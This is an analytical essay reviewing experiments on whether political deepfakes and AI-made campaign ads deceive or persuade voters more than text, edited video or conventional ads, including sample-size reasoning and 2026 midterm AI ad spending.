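Disinformation researchers tend to expect the most harm from fake video. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated video deepfakes as more threatening than AI-made audio, images or text. Experiments on ordinary people support that ranking less than one might expect, though some of the most careful comparisons with older fakes used clips from 2020 and 2023.

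### The matched-fake design

A fair experiment presents one false claim in several forms. Suppose the claim is that a senator told donors she would raise the retirement age. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to five groups. One watches a deepfake of the senator saying it, one hears an audio clip, one reads a headline, one sees genuine footage cut or miscaptioned to suggest the same thing, and one sees nothing about it. Researchers then ask everyone whether the senator said it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in belief between them must come from what they saw.

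The experiment needs a group that sees nothing because some people, especially the senator's opponents, will believe the claim anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of that group believe it, compared with 40% of those who read the headline and 42% of those who watched the deepfake. Without the headline group, the experiment would accurately show that the deepfake more than quadrupled belief. Including the headline group shows that a typed sentence would have produced 30 of the 32 extra points, so AI was responsible for only 2.

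### Elizabeth Warren's invented scandals

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) followed this plan except for the edited footage. The article appeared in the Journal of Politics in April 2025, but the researchers ran the experiments in autumn 2020, on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. The fakes targeted Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator who had sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

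According to Nieman Lab, the researchers filmed a professional Warren impersonator in a kitchen like the one in Warren's own campaign videos. They based her lines on things Warren had said and on remarks by other Democrats caught on live microphones, to make the scandals plausible. In scandals listed by Digital Content Next, Warren calls Joe Biden a paedophile, says the same of Donald Trump, or revives an old controversy over her claim to an indigenous identity. Industry partners helped turn the performances into deepfakes.

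Respondents scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of genuine stories about the Democratic candidates. Some feeds also included one of the scandals, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy skit by an obvious impersonator. Other respondents saw a real attack ad against Warren or nothing extra. The researchers counted people as deceived if they were more confident that the scandal was real than that it was not. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024) reports that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the headline 42%.

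Neither the headline nor the audio, which used the impersonator's own voice, needed AI. Compared with either one, the AI-specific effect on belief was about zero. If the six groups were roughly equal in size, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about four points, but probably not a much larger one. The attack ad contained no fake to believe, so it was used to compare opinions of Warren. The deepfake did not lower those opinions significantly more than the ad did.

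In an earlier version of the paper, which has slightly different figures, 30% believed the skit and 47% believed the deepfake. The 17-point gap is a rough estimate of what disguising the performer with AI added, though some of it may be due to the skit's comic presentation. But a campaign could have achieved about the same result without AI by releasing the audio alone, which 48% believed.

Republicans and people with more sexist attitudes were more likely than others to believe the scandals, but each group believed the different formats about equally often. People who knew more about politics were no harder to fool.

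In a second task, the same respondents watched eight news videos and tried to identify the deepfakes. In the earlier version of the paper, they were right 55% of the time. Plausible deepfakes were much harder to spot. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation.

Respondents also misjudged genuine clips, and party mattered more for these than for the fakes. Half of Republicans but 20% of Democrats believed that real footage of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election was genuine. A real clip of Trump urging Americans to be careful about Covid-19 was believed by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Knowing that deepfakes exist may have given people an excuse to reject real footage, though partisans presumably rejected unwelcome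 footage before 2020 as well.

### Edited video as the older fake

For many campaigns, the most likely substitute for a deepfake is genuine footage with misleading cuts. Barari and colleagues did not test this, but *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) did. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four were based on a real interview in which she talked about Christian values in Europe. One group saw the unaltered interview with an accurate caption. The other three saw a caption claiming that she "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome, above either the unaltered interview, a cheap fake with sound spliced in from her other interviews, or a deepfake. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded new words and the app Reface matched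 von der Leyen's lips to them.

Participants rated the deepfake the least credible of the four versions. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees. Agreement averaged 3.47 among people who saw the genuine post, 3.87 with the false caption alone, 4.01 with the deepfake and 4.25 with the cheap fake. The difference between the deepfake and the cheap fake was not statistically significant. Viewers evidently can distrust a clip and still absorb some of its message, so a low credibility rating does not mean that a fake failed.

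The two fakes were not exactly matched. In the spliced version, von der Leyen says in her own voice that "Christian refugees are welcome", which is milder than what the imitator said and probably easier to believe. Still, a campaign choosing between splicing and a deepfake would face the same trade-off.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, disagrees with Barari and colleagues about text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan used fake sex, corruption and prejudice scandals about an innocent politician. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. Cheaply edited videos did as much damage as deepfakes, however, so Dan also found no advantage for AI over older video editing. Dan measured reputation, which a fake can damage even if people don't believe it, and Weikmann and colleagues mention that the politician was fictitious. People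 who already had firm views about Warren may have judged the scandals by those views, whatever the format, while people shown an unknown politician could judge only by the fake itself. If that explains the disagreement, fake video is a greater danger to little-known local candidates than to famous ones.

In a smaller Irish experiment, fake video and audio also had some advantage over text. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a first-year undergraduate quickly made deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available online tools, and 443 people took part. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that 6% of people given only text later "remembered" the invented event, compared with 14% of those given fake audio or video, but the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text overall. Both the audio and video were AI-generated, and no group heard a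 human impersonator, so the eight-point difference could be due to hearing a voice rather than to AI.

In *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) ran two experiments with 874 and 733 people and found that videos edited without AI were no more credible than false text or false still images.

### Political speeches as transcript, audio and video

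People may believe video more than text partly because it resembles the world more closely, but video also contains more details that a faker can get wrong. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, tested how well people could tell real speeches by Trump and Biden from invented ones. In their first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, knowing that half were fake and learning after each answer whether they had been right. They were right 57% of the time from transcripts, 81% from audio, and 86% from video with sound. Another 41,313 people who found the experiment online did worse on transcripts, at 43%, but nearly as well on video.

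These figures measure how well people distinguish real speeches from fake ones, while Barari and colleagues' main figures measure how many people a single fake deceived. Both results count against the idea that video fools people more than text. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, video and audio mostly helped people recognize the fakes.

A better synthetic voice removed some of the clues that give deepfakes away. In a second experiment with 302 people, Groh and colleagues improved the deepfakes with 2023 software and gave each invented speech two soundtracks, one by a voice actor and one by a text-to-speech program imitating the president. Viewers recognised 83% of the deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice. When the researchers compared the 16 speeches one by one, the drop was statistically significant for only five. The Warren deepfakes from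 2020 had a human voice, so they could not have shown this effect.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that visible flaws in deepfakes also lower credibility. In September 2023, they showed 365 Americans a talk about viruses, using a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both for some viewers. Similar flaws probably made 2020 deepfakes less believable, whereas headlines have no such flaws. A 2026 deepfake with fewer flaws might therefore be believed more than a headline, even though the Warren clips were believed only as much as one.

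Better generators might not make fakes more believable, because viewers of a flawless video, much like readers of a transcript, have only the content to judge. The Clinton clip fooled so many people largely because she said nothing surprising, and a better generator cannot make an absurd confession more plausible.

Groh and colleagues also reused 12 clips from Barari and colleagues' study, and their participants judged about 84% of them correctly. Barari and colleagues' own respondents were correct 55% of the time on their eight videos. That gap is much larger than the one between the two soundtracks. Groh and colleagues recruited about three years later from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, who may have been more attentive or more used to deepfakes. Accuracy figures from different experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether fakes have improved.

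### Current generators

Most tests of newer generators ask people to sort AI images from real ones. Pavão (2025) used portraits in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* and picked the most convincing of several attempts at each, as someone posting a fake might. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) gave professionals unlimited time for each picture. Three other experiments used silent or wordless video clips: *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) and *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

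| Test | AI material | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Portraits from Midjourney v7 | 165 volunteers | 54% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Photorealistic stills | 32 US intelligence analysts | 72%, and 9 points more after half an hour's training |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | 87 people with no professional expertise | 60%, but 43% for clips made with Veo 3 |
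| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 973 US adults | 62.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Five-second physical scenes from Veo 3.1 | 40 adults | 66.4% |

Viewers identified 43% of the Veo 3 clips as AI, below the 50% expected from guessing, and took the rest for real footage. But Sarfraz and colleagues also found that people mistook slightly more than half of the genuine nature clips for AI. By 2025, people judging good AI images on looks alone were often close to guessing.

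Being unable to tell whether a picture is real is different from believing what it shows. Someone who guesses "real" for half the pictures in a test may not believe any of them. Groh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a deepfake of Obama left people uncertain more often than it misled them. People may also act on a picture without believing it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. Kamali and colleagues present this as misclassification, but stopping the trains would also have been right if Network Rail was only unsure whether the picture was real.

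Viewers of political fakes also have more context than participants in these tests. Pavão removed obvious celebrities, and Xue and colleagues used subjects such as health and the environment instead of politicians. A voter who sees a family photograph of Abdul El-Sayed with Hasan Piker may know something about both men, the season's attacks and the group that published it. Given the 54% figure, the picture's appearance may not help that voter, but the figure doesn't measure whether the voter will believe it.

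In a 2026 Utah Valley University study, researchers asked 632 people how they would vote on an invented ballot initiative, showed them one of four videos, and asked again. Two videos were real and two were deepfakes. One video of each kind argued for the initiative and the other against it. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake said it was real. Only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as authentic, and the rest thought it was fake or were unsure. Viewers rated the deepfakes at least as credible as the real videos, and both kinds changed opinions by a similar amount.

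The study is good evidence that a synthetic speaker can now pass for a filmed one, but it compared deepfakes with genuine video, not with older fakes. It also measured whether viewers trusted a speaker's arguments, not whether they believed that a known politician had said something scandalous. The study suggests that a campaign with a willing spokesperson would do about as well by filming that person as by using a deepfake.

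The Utah researchers found that the most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong. Xue and colleagues found no such general overconfidence, as people's average certainty, 64%, almost matched their accuracy. But overconfident participants were more inclined to call videos human-made and to say they would share them.

None of these tests of current generators compared an AI fake with an older kind of fake making the same false claim. An experiment could do so with the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. One group would see the AI version, which shows her in tears; a second would see a version with tears painted by a retoucher; a third would see the genuine photograph with a caption saying she had cried; and a fourth would see the genuine photograph with a neutral caption. The experiment would show that people believe AI fakes more than older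 ones of that kind only if they believed the AI version more than the painted one.

### Warned subjects and distracted viewers

People in experiments are usually paid to pay attention, and many know that some of what they see is fake. People scrolling through a feed have neither reason to be careful. Some direct evidence supports the objection that we can therefore learn little about elections from laboratory results.

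Shi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 people who first watched clips normally and described each in a sentence, then watched other clips and said which were AI-generated. In one AI clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while a single stick on the apparatus turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus. In Pavão's study, participants spent about seven seconds on each portrait, and the quickest answers were little better than guesses. Both results suggest that people scrolling through a feed would spot fakes less accurately than the table shows.

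The wording of a question can also make people suspicious. To avoid this, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 people for their thoughts after they watched a video. Some saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi making a plausible appeal for the parties to come closer together, while others saw deepfakes of her attacking her own party or praising the Republicans. Those who distrusted the plausible deepfake mostly thought Pelosi was insincere, which suggests they took the footage as real. People who saw the implausible deepfakes also doubted the footage itself.

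The objection is weaker against Barari and colleagues' main result, because they placed the scandal among genuine stories in a feed and asked people to look for fakes only in the second task. They also gave some respondents information about deepfakes or reminders to think about accuracy, which sometimes weakened the deepfakes' effects, but only somewhat. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study of 1,093 UK residents by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, in which even the group warned about deepfakes was poor at finding them. Respondents in all these studies still knew they were taking part in research.

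Careless viewing makes people more likely to believe every sort of fake, including a false headline. It increases the AI-specific effect only if it raises belief in deepfakes more than belief in older kinds of fakes. That could happen, because a careful viewer can spot an odd mouth movement in a deepfake, while a headline has no similar flaw to notice. Laboratory comparisons of deepfakes with text may therefore understate the advantage of AI, particularly for older deepfakes with visible flaws. But someone who reads the caption and scrolls on gets the same false claim whichever video is below it. How carefully people watch should also matter less for current generators, because even attentive people often miss their flaws.

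The most direct test would put matched fakes into people's real feeds, but researchers would have to deceive voters about real politicians. Hameleers and colleagues declined to publish their Pelosi deepfakes because they feared the clips would circulate without an explanation.

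## Testing whether AI images change opinions and votes more

Researchers may be unwilling to plant deepfakes in voters' feeds, but they have tested hundreds of genuine campaign ads, and some campaigns have let them randomise real mailings, phone calls and broadcasts. Those experiments provide a baseline for judging whether AI images persuade people more. The persuasion effect is the average change in opinion or vote intention caused by seeing a message, measured against a control group. It is very small for ordinary ads, so any extra effect from AI would be hard to detect.

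### What ordinary ads achieve

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks they recruited a national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people. Some watched one or two of that week's prominent campaign ads and others watched an ad for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people. The average ad moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Attack ads and promotional ads had about the same effect, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

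One ad in the last days of the campaign seemed to move opinion by 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. (The article first printed a figure above 0.5, which *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects.) Three other ads seemed to backfire badly. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen just these four, and theorists would have started explaining them. But the spread across all 59 experiments was about what chance would produce in samples of that size. A single striking result from a deepfake experiment could also be due to chance.

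An ad's effect on survey answers minutes after viewing may not last until people vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 experiments on real campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then added nine of their own. Contact within two months of a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.29 to 0.55 points. Earlier contact sometimes persuaded voters, but the effect soon faded. One television campaign moved voters by 5.4 points when researchers surveyed them immediately, but the researchers detected no effect when they asked later.

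This evidence is weaker for ads than for doorstep conversations. Only four of the 29 estimates close to an election concern television or online ads, and Kalla and Broockman's "best guess" for the effect of those ads is zero. They also found that campaigns can persuade people when the ballot carries no party label. The average effect in ballot measure elections was 3.2 points. Their estimate for primaries is larger, at 4.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4.

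Coppock and colleagues disagree with Kalla and Broockman about primaries. In the Coppock experiments, general election ads did slightly better than primary ads, though not significantly. Those experiments covered presidential primaries, in which voters already knew a lot about several of the candidates, so the results could differ in obscure local primaries. If Kalla and Broockman are right, the AI video of John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, which Ken Paxton shared during the Texas Republican primary, had a better chance of moving votes than the AI ads Paxton ran against James Talarico in the autumn.

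In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed far more data, covering every test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a commercial ad-testing platform. The tests included 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The average immediate effect of an ad on vote choice was 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The presidential figure is close to the 0.7 points from 2016, and the others suggest that ads have larger effects when voters know less about the candidates.

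Hewitt and colleagues also found that an ad could easily be 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average. But neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb predicted which ads would do well, and features that helped in 2018 failed to help in 2020. The researchers conclude that campaigns should spend more on testing. Several of them worked for Swayable, which sells such tests, but they used the company's complete archive, so nobody could have left out disappointing results.

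The survey figures and the field figures are compatible if most of an ad's effect disappears outside the survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%. For the 0.7 points from 2016, that leaves 0.1 points, close to Kalla and Broockman's 0.13. The experts probably knew the field results when they answered, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

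### Photographs, faces and moving pictures

Researchers have also experimented with candidates' photographs. *The Image and the Vote* (Rosenberg, Bohan and colleagues, 1986) investigated the common but then little-studied assumption that a candidate's appearance affects votes. In Shawn Rosenberg's later work, described by the Los Angeles Times (1989), a makeup artist and a studio photographer produced good and bad pictures of six women aged 19 to 65. Makeup made broad faces look narrower and long faces broader, and altered hairlines. Rosenberg put the pictures on invented campaign flyers with a party label to learn whether a candidate's looks suggest fitness for office and how far that affects votes. Rosenberg said the team found it "could manipulate most of the things we're talking about".

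These women were not real candidates, so participants had only a face, a party and a flyer to judge by, whereas voters in an actual Senate race have months of other information. A picture probably matters more in a race few people follow than in a prominent one.

An experiment from the 2004 election found large effects even though everybody knew the candidates. Stanford reported that researchers blended each participant's face into a photograph of George W. Bush or John Kerry, using a mix of 40% participant and 60% candidate so that nobody would consciously notice. People who saw the real photographs preferred Bush by 46% to 44%. Those shown the Bush blend preferred him by 13 points, while those shown the Kerry blend preferred Kerry by 7 points.

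Chance probably inflated these effects. If they are real, a doctored portrait can change several times as many votes as a professionally made attack ad. The lead moved by 9 to 11 points, which means about 5 people in every 100 changed sides, and reliably detecting a change of that size takes roughly 1,600 people in each group. The researchers made the portraits with morphing software from 2004. AI would make them quicker to produce, but a campaign would still need a photograph of every voter it wanted to target.

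Other experiments test what moving pictures add to words. According to a familiar story, people who heard the first Kennedy–Nixon debate of 1960 on the radio thought Nixon had won, while television viewers preferred Kennedy. Listeners and viewers had chosen their own medium, though, and may have differed from the start. In a 2003 study, James Druckman randomly assigned people to watch the debate or only hear it. Seeing the debate made people more likely to think Kennedy had won. But an opinion about who won an old debate is much easier to change than a vote in a current election.

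Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared videos of political messages with transcripts of the same messages. People were more ready to believe that the event had happened when they saw the video, but the video changed their opinions only a little more than the transcript did. The test used genuine clips, so its results are compatible with the finding that people believed invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren equally often as video, audio and text. The results suggest that even if better AI video makes fakes more believable, opinions will change less than belief does.

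### AI ads against ads made without AI

Several recent studies come close to comparing an AI ad with its no-AI substitute, and their results point in different directions.

*Machine Influence* (Jain, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brandeis University, reports the largest advantage for AI. Jain showed 868 American adults pairs of flyers from an invented state legislative primary and asked which candidate they would choose. ChatGPT made half the flyers and people designed the rest, and participants did not know that AI might be involved. The AI flyers raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 6.7 points (interval 3.9 to 9.6). Participants did not find the AI flyers more authentic, but felt more hopeful and less worried after seeing them.

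The interval accounts for the number of participants but probably not for the choice of flyers. If the human designers were mediocre, the experiment would find the same advantage with any number of participants, and a professional designer might have removed it. The experiment also used a primary between unknown candidates, where design has more room to matter. The result is still interesting because it does not depend on deception. It suggests that a small campaign without a good designer can benefit from using AI to make better-looking material.

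Researchers at Syracuse University and the polling firm Ipsos found the opposite for commercial ads (Greenwood, 2026, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*). They showed 3,000 consumers ten brands' ads made by people and ten made with AI. The AI ads were on average 14% weaker on short-term effectiveness and 17% weaker on long-term value to the brand. Only 25% of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence, so dislike of ads recognised as AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The AI versions did best when the ad posed a simple problem and offered a product to solve it, and worst when it told a story. Attack ads are usually closer to the first kind. But the researchers based the AI ads on briefs derived from the brands' original ads, and an imitation may do worse than the original whoever makes it.

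Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports a test of 15 video and image ads about abortion, which agencies made using AI to different degrees. In the test, 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states saw one of the ads or a placebo. The AI-assisted ads matched the human-made ones only some of the time, and the teams that used more AI did better. Higher Ground Labs funds political technology for Democrats, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The ads also date from August 2024, when agencies had much weaker video tools than they have now.

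The best evidence on scandal and on persuasion by a lifelike speaker still comes from Barari and colleagues' Warren experiment and the Utah Valley University study. Deepfakes did not clearly change opinions more than a real attack ad did in the Warren experiment, or more than genuine videos did in the Utah Valley study.

Some researchers have looked for a backlash against an ad's sponsor. In a 2024 New York University study, more than 1,000 people watched ads by fictional candidates. An AI label on an attack ad hurt the candidate who ran it more than the one it attacked, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Scott Babwah Brennen, one of the researchers, told Marketplace (2024) that viewers from the other party already rated the sponsor so low that their opinion had little room to fall. A campaign therefore risks putting off its own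 supporters, who supply its donations and volunteers.

These results show a penalty for the label, though, and the label alone can cause it. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation made two versions of a mock mayoral ad from the same script, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a disclaimer increased distrust even when the ad contained no AI. Higher Ground Labs found no backlash against AI-assisted ads. If viewers punish a sponsor only when they know it used AI, sponsors who don't disclose it will usually avoid the penalty.

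Comparing one AI ad with one conventional ad also misses that cheaper production lets a campaign make more versions, which gives it more chances of a good one. In Hewitt and colleagues' figures for the 2020 races below the presidency, ads move vote choice by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of three versions would have an expected effect of 1.6 points and the best of 20 an expected effect of 2.1. With perfect testing, a campaign that made 20 versions instead of three would gain half a point, even if AI ads were on average exactly as persuasive as conventional ones. Real tests would find the best version only some of the time, so the gain would be smaller, and it would shrink again outside the survey.

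The much stronger results for AI persuasion come from conversations rather than images. Ynet's *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* covers studies of chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive chat moved opinion by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use moved it by 1 point.

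### How many people a comparison needs

Most of these studies are too small for the question. People's opinions vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to any ad, and an experiment has to find the difference between two ads against that variation. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of people needed in each group is then

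n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference² ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both group averages. If the difference is measured in standard deviations, the variance is 1, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because the difference is squared.

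| Difference between the two ads | The same difference in an evenly split vote | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 standard deviations | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 1 point | 39,250 |

The differences worth looking for are the smallest in the table or smaller still. Suppose an AI ad were twice as persuasive as the average 2016 ad, a very large advantage by advertising standards. It would move vote intention by 1.4 points instead of 0.7. Detecting the extra 0.7 points would take about 80,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as Coppock and colleagues recruited for all 59 experiments. Detecting a doubled effect on their five-point opinion scale would take about 14,700 people in each group, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 1.5.

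The Utah study had 632 participants, or 316 per group if half of them saw a deepfake. If the true gap were 0.05 standard deviations, a study of that size would have about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. To be significant, its estimate would have to be at least 0.16 standard deviations, about three times the true gap. Small studies therefore tend to miss small effects or overestimate them.

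Barari and colleagues split 5,724 participants into six groups of about 950, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between the deepfake and the attack ad. Their study could therefore rule out a large advantage for deepfakes over ordinary attack ads, but not a small one. Higher Ground Labs had 37,867 participants, but only about 2,400 for each ad if the groups were equal. At that size, the experiment could reliably distinguish two ads only if they differed by at least about 4 points in vote choice, although pooling several ads of each kind makes smaller differences detectable.

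"No significant difference" can therefore mean either that two ads are about equally persuasive or that the study could not tell. The confidence interval distinguishes the two. An interval from −0.16 to 0.16 standard deviations includes AI advantages several times larger than the whole effect of an average presidential ad, whereas one from −0.02 to 0.02 would exclude any advantage that matters much. Researchers who want to show that two ads are equivalent should state beforehand how small a difference they would ignore. If they choose 0.05 standard deviations, they need about 6,900 people per group, slightly more than they would need to detect a difference of that size.

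Researchers can get the same precision with fewer participants by asking people's opinion before showing the ad, as the Utah team did, and using the earlier answer to remove much of the variation. This multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. Views of well-known politicians are very stable, so r might be 0.9, which would reduce the number needed from 6,280 to about 1,200. However, some participants will guess the purpose of the experiment or stick to their first answer to be consistent.

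Adding participants to an experiment cannot make up for testing too few ads. An experiment with 100,000 people and one ad of each kind would measure the difference between those two ads very precisely, but it would provide little evidence about AI ads in general.

### Reading the 2026 midterms

Before the election, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the AI ads appeared effective to political strategists and experts. Afterwards, Javaid (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans had lost races up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

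Neither verdict follows from the results. We can observe the vote Talarico received, but not how much the AI ads changed it. The ads may have worked by reducing his margin, even though he still won. They may also have had no effect, or have helped him by annoying Texans.

Comparing targeted candidates with others doesn't solve the problem, because the sponsors chose their targets. In an invented example, Republican groups run AI ads against 20 Democrats in close races who would otherwise have averaged 50.8% of the vote. The ads lower their average by 0.4 points, to 50.4%. In 20 safely Republican districts where no one runs AI ads, the Democrats average 44%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that AI attacks raise the target's vote share by 6.4 points, when they actually lowered it by 0.4.

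An analyst could compare each candidate's result with the party's result in the same place at the previous election, which removes many of the fixed differences between districts. But this method has another problem in 2026. According to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 90% of the AI ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and the Republicans had a bad year. Anything else that hurt Republicans most in competitive races would look like a backlash against AI. If Democrats had run most of the AI ads, the same method might have made the ads look very effective.

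AI ads were evidently not powerful enough to rescue the party that relied on them from an unfavourable year, though few researchers would have expected them to be, given what ordinary ads achieve. The comparison with the no-AI substitute is even harder, because it requires estimating the effect of the conventional ads Republicans would otherwise have bought. As The New Republic points out, a campaign usually has no control group, since no candidate will stop advertising to find out whether the ads work.

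### What a field test would need

A campaign could agree to vary its ads at random. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) show how this can work. They randomised where digital ads ran, delivered more than 1.1 million impressions, and measured the effect on the Democratic vote share in each precinct, the smallest area for which officials count votes. The effect was small, and they estimated it fairly precisely. Precinct counts don't depend on people answering surveys or remembering ads.

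To test whether AI images persuade voters more than conventional ones, a campaign would need three groups of precincts. One would get an AI ad, another a conventional ad with the same message, and the third no ad from that campaign. Comparing the AI ad with no ad would show only whether the AI ad worked. The effect specific to AI is the difference in results between the precincts that got the AI ad and those that got the conventional ad.

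The campaign would also have to decide whether to give both versions the same number of impressions or the same budget. With equal impressions, the test measures which ad is more persuasive per viewer, while with equal budgets it also counts the extra viewers reached with the money saved on production. The two designs could easily give different results.

Sample size is the main obstacle here too. If precinct vote shares still have a standard deviation of 3 points after allowing for the previous election, detecting a half-point difference between two versions would take about 565 precincts for each. But half a point is several times the effect Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact as a whole. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 14,000 precincts per version, or 42,000 for the three groups, more than any single Senate race has. The ads would also miss many voters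 in each precinct. If they reached only half, the average difference across the precinct would be half as large, and the campaign would need four times as many precincts.

Researchers would therefore have to combine many campaigns, as Hewitt and colleagues did with survey tests. An archive of that size would be valuable even without field experiments if it recorded whether and how each ad's makers had used AI. It would still need matched pairs, because campaigns don't choose at random which ads to make with AI.

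Working with campaigns would ease the ethical problem of showing fakes to voters, since the researchers would be randomising who sees an ad that the campaign intended to run anyway. But university researchers would still be helping a campaign to improve a deception. They could avoid this by starting with AI ads that don't deceive anyone about what was filmed, such as visual metaphors, though the results might not carry over to realistic fakes.

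Even a perfect randomised trial would miss a backlash that spread through the news. In 2026, Democrats tried to present the AI ads as the mark of a party that doesn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Political Wire. Voters heard that argument whether or not they had seen the ads, so in a trial it would reach all three groups of precincts about equally and its effect would not show up in the comparison between them.

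## Measuring how much fabricated imagery AI adds

Even if AI fakes persuade no better than fakes made with older methods, AI would still matter if it led voters to see many more fakes. Measurements of this depend on what qualifies as an AI image, how researchers find cases and which total they divide the count by.

### The Wesleyan counts

The best-known count for the 2026 midterms comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. On 28 May it reported 33 ads made at least partly with AI, on which sponsors had spent at least $19.7 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) puts the total at 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 220 ads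 and $137 million through 11 October. After the election, Deck reported a total of $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

An ad counts if AI tools generated or enhanced any part of it. Rogelberg notes that this covers everything from a generated handshake used in place of stock footage to a synthetic likeness of a candidate. One AI-made handshake is therefore enough to count the whole ad and all the money spent on showing it.

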